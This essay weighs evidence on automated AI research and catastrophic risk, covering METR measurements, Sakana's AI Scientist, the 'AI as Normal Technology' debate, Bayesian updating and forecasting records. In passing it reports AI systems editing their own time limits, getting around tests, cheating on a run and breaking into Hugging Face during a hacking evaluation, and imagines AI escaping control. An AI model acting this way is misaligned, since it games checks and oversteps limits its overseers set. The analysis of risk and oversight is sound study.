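Research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is the hardest ability to fit to a trend. Developers can train a model to write working code by rewarding code that passes tests. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so developers have little to reward in the meantime. Models could therefore keep getting better at coding for years without a matching improvement in taste.

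METR has begun to measure the rate of improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) is an update that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since otherwise this finding would conflict with the staff's judgement.

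An earlier METR experiment shows a similar pattern on a real research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR gave six models a highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 per run to improve it, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain, and most of their time goes into ideas that fail. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

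These results support the trend argument only in part. Models have improved at tasks that call for judgement, so their taste seems to be improving. But a move from "below" to "borderline" can't be measured as a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. OpenAI's researchers are similarly unsure. They told the company that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to iXBT, but one who still trusted his own judgement over the agents' doubted that his advantage would last long.

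Some dangerous abilities may not depend on research taste. Software can check whether a program has broken into a computer, so hacking resembles the tasks in METR's suite much more than choosing a research direction does. The premise that progress on the measured tasks leads to dangerous abilities is therefore stronger for hacking than for the kind of research that would let AI improve itself without people.

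### Whether there is time to prepare

The claim that preparation takes longer than the time left is the least supported by measurement. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who help write the International AI Safety Report for governments, offer a small piece of evidence. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and by October they had published an early update because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. Writing a new law or securing a data centre takes longer than updating a report.

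In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez worries that each new model will arrive sooner than the last and leave less time to check that it is safe before it helps build the next one. She cites Anthropic's plan to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time AI doubles its rate of progress. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe it had reached that point. In November, METR estimated a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

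A fair objection to the claim that time is running out is that it doesn't specify which event is approaching. A month-long horizon, a system that automates all AI research and a loss of human control are different events, and years could separate them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how long adequate preparation would take either, partly because people disagree about what it would include. Without reliable estimates of both the time available and the time needed, the claim is a judgement about the balance of risks.

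That judgement is easier to defend for precautions that take little money or effort than for a long halt to development. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but less likely than not. He rejects any plan that assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, as well as any plan that assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

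## The view that the alarm outruns the evidence

Some people accept that AI is improving quickly but think that talk of catastrophe goes beyond what anyone has shown. Some of them call the fear premature, because automated research might become dangerous but the public evidence does not show that it is about to. Others call it misplaced, because they think even an excellent automated researcher would not bring about the catastrophes that alarmed people describe. A well-documented result from an AI laboratory could change the minds of the first group, but it would have much less effect on the second, who already expect AI to keep improving.

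### Why the fear may be premature

Companies choose which demonstrations to publicize, and striking ones attract customers and investors. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined the claim with three colleagues and found that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google did not say how many attempts it took to write the prompt. In an earlier run the agents had apparently cheated, so Google added safeguards and started again. Simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public code, but Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied any. It also did not release the prompt, the code or the logs.

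Kapoor and Narayanan gave Google credit for publishing the cost and thought the run added to the evidence that agents can work for a long time without getting stuck. But they complained that outsiders could not tell how much of the achievement came from the model and how much from the people who prepared the run. Sakana AI had been more open. It had released its code, so nostalgebraist could check the account of the time limit.

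Fluent writing adds to the difficulty, because a weak paper can have the same polished abstract and figures as a good one. Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, doubted that more medium-quality papers were worth having. He reasoned that people who write them may go on to do better work, but an AI system might produce slop forever. A commenter replied that most progress in machine learning comes from small improvements accumulating. That reply is persuasive if the small results are sound, but a reader cannot judge this from the prose.

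Test scores can mislead in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor give a medical example in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. An automated research system could likewise score well by producing things that usually accompany good research, such as tidy code, without being good at research.

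Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, according to a summary by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion. Ramez Naam has argued that further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing power. A November 2026 article in Mother Jones pointed out that nobody can be sure this spending will continue. If spending slowed, progress might slow too, and forecasts based on the years of rising budgets would then predict advances too early.

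METR's report on Anthropic is the main evidence against this explanation. METR says that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. But Mother Jones reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Four METR researchers saw the data over eleven weeks, and everyone else has to trust their interpretation. Even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is among the most alarmed, said that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

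AI has had modest effects outside tests compared with its scores on them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but in an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson still found average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This is evidence against predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a system could speed up research inside one company, or help someone build a weapon, without any visible effect on national statistics. A stronger argument for calling the fear premature is that evidence about research itself is missing.

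### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, and expect it to have profound effects over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a new technique to its effects on society into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through the same kind of feedback loop,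 but it took over two decades because mistakes on public roads can kill people.

Recursive self-improvement would leave most of these limits in place. A program that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for drug trial results. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so better technical design cannot remove them. They added that a breakthrough announced the next day would be no reason to become more sceptical of their view, just as the disappointing release of GPT-5 was no reason to adopt it.

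They also doubt that more research output means more progress. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. If that applies to machine learning, a large number of automated papers could slow the field down by making its good ideas harder to notice. But the finding concerns human readers with limited time, and an AI company that runs automated research internally can test a promising idea whether or not anyone reads the paper.

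On safety, the essay distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. The tools they propose include audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", the security rule that a program gets only the access it needs for its task. They expect companies to test systems on minor jobs before trusting them with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them "as quickly as possible" would never be put in charge of a factory. A system that behaved well until it had enough power to misbehave would be harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that better AI can help solve.

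Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research can help find out. They think it resembles the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because there is no existing answer for more observation to reveal.

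The distinction is a good argument for research, but a weaker one for delaying precautions. Until the measurements came in, a 2% chance of impact was as good a reason to prepare as any other 2% chance of the same disaster. Waiting makes sense only if the answer will arrive in time to act on it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects to setting speculative risks aside in this way. It also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right aims (alignment).

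The essay's most vulnerable claim is that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The harm came from an evaluation, so it didn't depend on how quickly customers adopt a product. Automated AI research is similar, since a laboratory can use a research agent the same day it builds it. AI companies adopt their own technology within weeks, while hospitals and factories may take decades to adopt a technology. Many OpenAI employees now use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, according to Mother Jones.

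Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that good security practice would limit what an agent can do wherever it runs. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan has said that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to slow adoption. But he and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the September 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. At the time they thought the field was nowhere close to this. METR's findings at Anthropic don't show that the field has achieved it, but they make that view harder to defend.

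### Noah Smith's doubt about the debate

In November 2026 Smith argued that people were debating the wrong question. He doubted that knowing whether an intelligence explosion was coming would help anybody decide what to do, though he did not dispute that one would matter enormously.

Smith reasons that if some level of capability sets off an explosion, slower progress only postpones it. Halving the pace might move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he does not believe governments could enforce one. He borrows this point from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that competition would keep progress going even if every government feared the result. Smith also does not expect alignment research to keep up once an explosion begins, because the superintelligent system would then be doing that research itself.

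Smith's argument underrates what a delay could achieve. If developers halved the pace of capabilities while safety research advanced at a steady rate, researchers would have twice as long before AI reached the critical level to work on the system that starts the intelligence explosion. That system's aims may shape everything that follows. The value of five extra years depends on whether this work can succeed. Smith assumes it cannot, but most supporters of a slowdown disagree.

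He also argues that an explosion might not look very different from current progress. In about three years, AI went from failing to add numbers reliably to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. The economic effects could still be abrupt, because a technology often does little for an industry's productivity until it becomes worth adopting, then raises it quickly. Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machinery that found this pattern.

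His essay is therefore an odd source of comfort. If steady progress leads to superhuman AI anyway, showing that an explosion is unlikely addresses only one way AI could become dangerous. His argument works better against people who worry only about an explosion than against people who worry about AI in general.

### What overreaction would cost

The case for restraint depends partly on the harm false alarms do, including the loss of credibility. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones called predictions of catastrophe that soon an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover. If neither event has happened by the end of May 2027, Christiano will not have been proved wrong, since he gave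 only a chance, but many people will remember a failed prediction and may pay less attention to a later warning with better evidence. Warnings that give an early date for a disaster carry this risk far more than advice to run AI-written code in a sandbox.

A more concrete harm of excessive alarm is bad policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan examine proposals to keep powerful AI in few hands. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes it possible to control nuclear weapons. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best private ones, so a government would need ever wider powers over what people may build and publish to maintain these limits. The policy would also leave the world dependent on a few companies and a few models. A single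 flaw could then affect systems everywhere, as happened when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

American governments have overreached in this way before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalized posting any bomb-making information on the internet. Officials also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

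Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, making society better able to absorb harm wherever it comes from. For cyberattacks, that includes helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own weaknesses. For biological weapons, it includes stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would be useful even if AI proved harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept some restrictions, and think that testing models before release could give defenders valuable time.

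Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge two problems that weaken the comparison. An attacker, unlike a business, need not wait for slow organisational change before using a new capability, and the American government has done little to build resilience and is not good at the coordination it requires. A plan that governments are unlikely to carry out may protect people less than a cruder one that they would carry out. Some of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan favour, such as releasing models openly, would also make a dangerous superintelligence harder to contain, as they say in the 2025 essay.

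Fear of distant disasters can also draw attention from nearer harms. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, then job losses, mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press deserve more concern than a machine takeover. A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, points out that their case for patience does not extend to laws on present problems such as deepfakes and misinformation. How much attention one concern takes from the other is unclear. Transparency rules and whistleblower protections help with both, and Narayanan and Kapoor list them among the measures people on either side should support.

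### Whether pessimists check alarming claims

If people examine reassuring claims more closely than frightening ones, public alarm will exceed the evidence even when everyone is honest. In 2024, a commenter on nostalgebraist's correction of the AI Scientist story accused pessimists of rarely fact-checking arguments for pessimism in public while demanding extreme rigour from optimists. As evidence, the commenter said that the same optimistic people usually make such corrections, and that much the same people had clicked "agree" on this one. The commenter added that discussion would seem healthier if the correction had come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gwern, Mowshowitz or habryka, four well-known writers who worry about AI. The commenter deliberately did not address whether optimists are any better at checking their own side.

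Habryka replied that the claim seemed false. He said he had written dozens of comments correcting overly gloomy predictions, and had been among the loudest critics of research on AI and bioterrorism. He said he had started writing a similar correction in this case, but stopped when he saw that nostalgebraist had already made the right points. He offered to find at least three examples for each of the four people named, but said he would rather not spend the time.

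Neither of them counted any cases. Habryka's unfinished comment exposes a flaw in the accusation, because a pessimist who finds an error already corrected has no reason to correct it again, and outsiders see only the first person to correct it. But Mowshowitz had published the alarming version without checking the released code. A fair test would sample false claims from each side and record who corrected them and how long it took.

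### What past forecasts show

Many forecasts of AI progress have been too low, whereas they should have been too high if alarm regularly outran the evidence. In March, Clark (2026) pointed readers of *Import AI 448* to a post by Cotra called *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys panels of experts and practised forecasters, concluded the same year that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. These errors are evidence against treating a cautious expert consensus as a safe upper limit.

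*AI 2027*, the most dramatic forecast, erred in the other direction. Its team compared the scenario with events in 2025, and again in mid-2026, and both times judged that events had moved more slowly than the scenario predicted. Progress can beat the typical expert's forecast and still fall short of an extreme one. In November 2026, however, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, said that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all.

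Kokotajlo's earlier record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. They call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like "eerily accurate", but say that it mostly got the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Forecasters also widely expected AI to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor judged had not happened by September 2025. Few had foreseen people forming unhealthy attachments to chatbots. A forecaster who has been right about capabilities has therefore earned some trust in their predictions of what the next model will be able to do, but less in their predictions of its social effects.

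Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction is hard to test. They discount experiments in which participants only change their opinion or give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often do such things willingly. An AI that won debates and raised more donations than any human would therefore not refute the prediction. A decisive experiment would have to persuade people to do themselves real harm, which no ethics board would allow.

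## How far one demonstration should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to work out how much a demonstration like The AI Scientist should change an estimate of catastrophic risk.

### Working out the size of an update

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

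new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end in catastrophe. Evidence with a ratio of 1.2 changes the odds from 1:9 to 1.2:9, which is a probability of about 12%. A ratio of 3 changes them to 3:9, or 25%. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 10%, however striking the evidence is.

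The likelihood ratio for a program that writes weak papers should be close to 1, because both people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't expected such a program to appear. If someone thought it was 95% likely by 2024 in a world heading for catastrophe and 90% likely in a safe one, the ratio is 1.06, and an estimated 10% chance of catastrophe rises to 10.5%. To get a ratio of 3, they would need probabilities of something like 90% and 30%, which means believing that in a safe world probably nobody would have managed to connect a language model to a coding assistant and a paper template by then. Few sceptics held that view. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, expect capabilities to keep increasing.

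A person who had not expected such a program until 2030 learned mainly that it arrived sooner than they thought. That should raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that they think an earlier arrival makes catastrophe more likely.

The time-limit edit is more specific evidence and could have a higher likelihood ratio. But if the model was only fixing what looked like an error, it would probably have made the same edit whether or not the fears are justified. A program that broke a clearly stated rule to gain time it could use would be stronger evidence, because people who are calm about AI expect that less often than people who are alarmed by it.

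### Why expected changes must average out

A person's probability before a demonstration has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a laboratory is about to test whether its system can do a piece of research, and success and failure are equally likely. If success would raise someone's estimated probability of catastrophe from 10% to 14%, failure must lower it to 6%. Someone whose estimate would rise after a success but not fall after a failure should already have an estimate above 10%.

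A success that was nearly certain can't change the estimate much. If success is 90% likely and failure would lower the estimate from 10% to 6%, success can raise it only to about 10.4%. The likelihood ratio gave the same result for The AI Scientist.

People can still predict which way their beliefs will probably change. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, imagines someone who is 80% confident that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their overall estimate today is 42%. They should expect to become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that their estimate will rise to 50%, balanced by a 20% chance of a larger fall, to 10%. A commenter on the essay described the opposite pattern, in which someone who thinks that catastrophe will come by 2050 or never should grow a little calmer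 with each year that passes safely.

Averaging also means that the chance of a probability ever growing to x times its present size is at most 1 in x, because otherwise that outcome alone would pull the average above the present figure. A person who gives catastrophe a 1% chance should see at most a 10% chance of ever raising that to 10%. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million. Someone with that estimate should be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence will ever raise it to 0.2%. The same limit applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% certain of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

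Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. He had published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 alongside a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would put the danger at only about 8% if he were looking at such a system, but he realised he would be far more frightened than that.

Carlsmith argues that because of the way people imagine the future, they may accept that a capability is coming and still be surprised when they see it working. He advises imagining the working system now and adopting whatever level of worry seems reasonable. This advice is risky for people whose fear is unreliable when they face what they fear. Carlsmith gives the example of a passenger with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't revise the odds of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. He generally trusts his later self more,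 because it will have more information, but he calls this a judgement call.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each one reflects what its evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Suppose five teams each build a research system on GPT-4o, and each demonstration is given a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the five ratios gives 2.5, which raises the estimated probability that AI is dangerous from 10% to 22%. But once the first team has shown that GPT-4o can run experiments and write them up, the other four successes are likely whether or not AI is dangerous. If each of those four has a ratio of 1.02, all five demonstrations together raise the estimate to only about 13%.

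A system built on a much stronger model, or one that works in a field where software can't check the answer, would provide more new information. A second news report about the same incident adds very little. Several outlets reported the time-limit edit, for example, but nearly all of their information came from Sakana AI's own announcement.

### Why milestones look trivial once a machine passes them

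In September 2024, a month after The AI Scientist appeared, Scott Alexander used it in an essay on Astral Codex Ten to explain why demonstrations so rarely change minds. His first examples were tests of intelligence. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation should count as thinking. Chatbots have since fooled people, some as early as the 1960s, but nobody concluded that they were thinking. In the 1970s some scientists thought beating people at chess would be a sign of true intelligence, until Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of moves. In the 2010s several researchers said a machine would need real understanding to work out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to. When a GPT model managed it, they suggested it had seen the answers in training.

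The same thing happened with art, poetry, mathematical proofs and protein folding, and Alexander predicted it would happen with research too. He wrote that within a few years a system like Sakana AI's would get a paper past a real journal's threshold, "and nobody will be convinced of anything."

He then made the same argument about danger. He thought people in 2010 could easily have said what a dangerous AI would do: lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers had not programmed and did not want, and edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By his account, AI had done all of this by 2024, and every case was boring. Chatbots made up references because their training rewarded answers that people rated highly. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and tried to break up his marriage, which people found funny. The AI Scientist changed its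 time limit, and o1 got around a badly configured test.

Alexander imagined a future in which everyone knows that AI systems sometimes try to copy themselves across the internet and hide this from their programmers, and people leave the problem to the cybersecurity department. He concluded that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it." He admitted he couldn't call this attitude wrong, since it would have been foolish to declare intelligence solved after ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a therapist, or to panic when AI systems invented references. But the attitude left him unable to say where anyone should draw a red line.

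His list makes the case look stronger than it is, because he counts loose matches. A made-up reference, for example, is a poor example of what people in 2010 meant by an AI that lies to achieve its goals, which was a system that deceives people in order to get something. When a milestone is vague, an alarmed person can be right that a system has passed it while a calm person is also right that the case is trivial.

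### Whether moving the standard is bias or learning

Alexander endorses three explanations for why people abandoned their tests of intelligence, though he leans towards the third. Machines may be able to mimic intelligence without having it, people may be too proud to grant it to a machine, and "intelligence" may be a meaningless concept, because it always turns out to consist of parts that don't look intelligent.

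Mimicry can be tested, because a machine that has only learned a trick should fail at related tasks that a person with the real ability could do. ELIZA failed as soon as a conversation needed any knowledge, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Mimicry is a much less convincing explanation of language models' use of pronouns, which, as Alexander notes, nobody now claims they can't handle. Mimicry can still be dangerous, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers by imitating attacks in its training data does as much damage as one that understands what it is doing.

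Pride might explain why people refuse to call a machine intelligent, but not why the danger milestones also seemed dull, since admitting that a machine is dangerous doesn't hurt anyone's pride.

A reply on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily rejects the idea that intelligence is a meaningless concept, and denies that the shifting milestones are much like discovering that it is. This seems right. A chess program still wins after we learn that it works by search. Likewise, an explanation of alarming behaviour should reduce alarm only if it gives a reason to expect the behaviour to stop or stay harmless. The explanation that the prompt never mentioned the limit does this, because it implies that a clearer prompt would help. But a model that did something terrible would also be "only predicting the next word", so that explanation should not reduce alarm.

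People sometimes change the standard because they have learned something. Those who chose chess as a test believed that a machine without general intelligence was very unlikely to win. Deep Blue showed that this was false, which made winning at chess much weaker evidence than they had thought, so they were right to drop the test. But they should also have become less confident in their ability to choose the next one. It looks more like bias when someone questions a test only after a machine has passed it, never proposes a better one, and treats each pass as if it were the first. Alexander points out that single advances tend to look like mere tricks, but dismissing the whole series looks like moving the goalposts. Passing many different tests is better evidence of general intelligence than passing one, even after allowing for the overlap between them.

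### The incident that did frighten people

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested Alexander's prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, he himself listed ways to play the event down: the agents were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards, and the company may have set up the test environment badly. He called the episode neither conceptually new nor surprising.

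Many people were frightened anyway. Mowshowitz, in *AI #181*, called the events "our clearest fire alarm yet", and one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused training. These reactions refute the claim that nothing a real AI does will ever seem frightening. Alexander revised his view in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, and now thinks most people won't accept that an obvious problem is coming until it arrives, but do pay attention then.

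He was puzzled that Altman, who knew the literature on AI risk, had been surprised at all. Carlsmith's account of imagination offers an explanation, which is that a person can expect an event for years but feel it only when it happens.

Alexander also criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for finding reassurance in how little harm the attack had done. He compared this to someone who gets a cancer diagnosis and relaxes because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison works if people already know how the danger develops, as doctors do with cancer, but how the danger from AI develops is part of the dispute. Suppose someone hears that a first incident has happened, but not how severe it was. If learning that it killed people would raise their fear, learning that it killed nobody must lower it. Cowen was therefore entitled to take some comfort from the mild outcome, but it doesn't cancel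 the news that such attacks happen.

### Saying in advance what would change your mind

If people say publicly in advance what would change their mind, and by how much, others will notice if they later dismiss the test as meaningless. The AI safety group Redwood Research did this in April 2026, after Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's post was titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*.

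In the post, a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its present situation or with one in which its technical employees had no AI help but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. This is much more demanding than other possible meanings of "four times as productive". Quadrupling the number of employees would be worth much less, because people working in parallel can't replace one person who works faster. An employee might also need four times as long to do last week's tasks without AI, but that ratio would overstate the gain if they took on some of those tasks only because AI made them easy.

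If the fourfold gain were real in this sense, the post's median forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI able to take over the coding work of AI research, would shorten from four years to about 1.3. This is mainly because present models would have to be more capable than Redwood Research had thought, and less because progress would be faster from then on.

Redwood Research thought the fourfold gain Anthropic reported was very unlikely to be real. Its own rough guess was 1.55 times, and it believed well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic's figure came from a staff survey, but the company had not published the question or said how long people spent answering it. Outsiders couldn't try the model either, because Anthropic had not released it.

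The fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey is also hard to reconcile with the company's estimate that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research calculated that a little over fivefold would be enough. It assumed that research speeds up less than the work does, because experiments also need computing power, and that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs. On those assumptions, a fourfold uplift would already make progress about 1.75 times as fast. The survey probably measured something looser than serial labour acceleration.

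The condition is useful because it specifies a quantity, a threshold and the size of the change. But nobody can run the comparison, so the answer depends on how employees imagine working without AI. The condition also can't be checked directly against METR's later finding that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, because that finding concerns the pace of progress rather than staff productivity.

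Conditions that both sides accept are hard to find. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Although each side could summarise the other's arguments well, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 only rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

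Learning that AI had progressed in many capabilities would do little to change the beliefs of either the sceptics or the worried group, which is consistent with treating a program that writes papers as weak evidence. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The worried group cared more about whether researchers were learning to control AI. A demonstration that convinces one group may therefore not change the other's beliefs.

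Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves during a task, as at Hugging Face, and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. People who found the Hugging Face attack unremarkable could say now how likely they would consider catastrophe if an AI escaped in that way.

### When a small probability is enough to act on

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the forecasting project said the policy response should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Policy disagreements can also remain when people agree on the probability, because some precautions are much more burdensome than others.

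The table below uses invented numbers to show why. A catastrophe does 10,000 units of harm. A cheap precaution, such as running AI-written code in a sandbox, costs 2 units and removes a twentieth of the risk. An expensive one, such as a long halt to development, costs 1,000 units and removes half the risk. Each entry is the expected harm avoided minus the cost.

| Chance of catastrophe | Cheap precaution | Expensive precaution |
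|---|---|---|
| 1% | +3 | −950 |
| 10% | +48 | −500 |
| 12% | +58 | −400 |
| 25% | +123 | +250 |

The cheap precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.4%, and the expensive one at any probability above 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would move a person from 10% to about 12%, which changes neither decision. Evidence with a ratio of 3 would move the same person to 25%, which justifies the expensive precaution.

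These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed harm. Someone who thinks human extinction is ten times worse than the table assumes would accept the expensive precaution at a probability of 2%. Much of the argument about slowing AI development is over how bad the harm would be and whether a halt would work, and no demonstration of a research system can settle either question.

A single probability can also hide how little anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. A person going by the visible sides might put the probability of rolling a star at one third. But any of the three hidden sides could also have stars, so the true probability could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Similarly, an expert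 who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% may have good evidence on both sides or almost none. Lohn proposes that experts report how much evidence they have for catastrophe, how much they have against it, and how much they don't know.

Better evidence matters most for decisions about expensive measures. In one of Lohn's examples, an expert can only place the probability between 0.1% and 99.7%. Nearly all of that range is above the 0.4% needed to justify the cheap precaution. The 20% needed to justify the expensive one falls well inside the range, so that decision calls for better evidence.

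Brian Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* discusses a theorem that the expected value of an informed decision, calculated before the information arrives, is never lower than that of an uninformed one. The table's numbers can be used to calculate what better evidence would be worth. Suppose a person at 10% could commission a study with a one-in-four chance of raising their estimate to 25% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 5%. Without the study, they would reject the expensive precaution. With it, they have a one-in-four chance of learning that the precaution is worth 250 units, so the study is worth up to 62.5 units to them. If the expected loss from waiting for the results is greater than that, because the danger may arrive first, they should decide without the study.

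## How good automated research papers are when outsiders judge them

At first, only The AI Scientist's developers and their automated reviewer graded its papers. In early 2025, two computer scientists and a student who had no part in building the program tested it with GPT-4o (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*). They ran it on "green" recommender systems, a field that tries to save energy in software that suggests films or products.

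The evaluators spent about 15 hours writing the template of working code that the program needed, although they had expected to just type in a request and let it work. They also supplied two sample ideas. The program added ten of its own and rated all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small portions of data at a time. Its literature search relied on matching keywords, and one of its papers cited none of the earlier work on its topic, even though that work used exactly the same name and was in the database.

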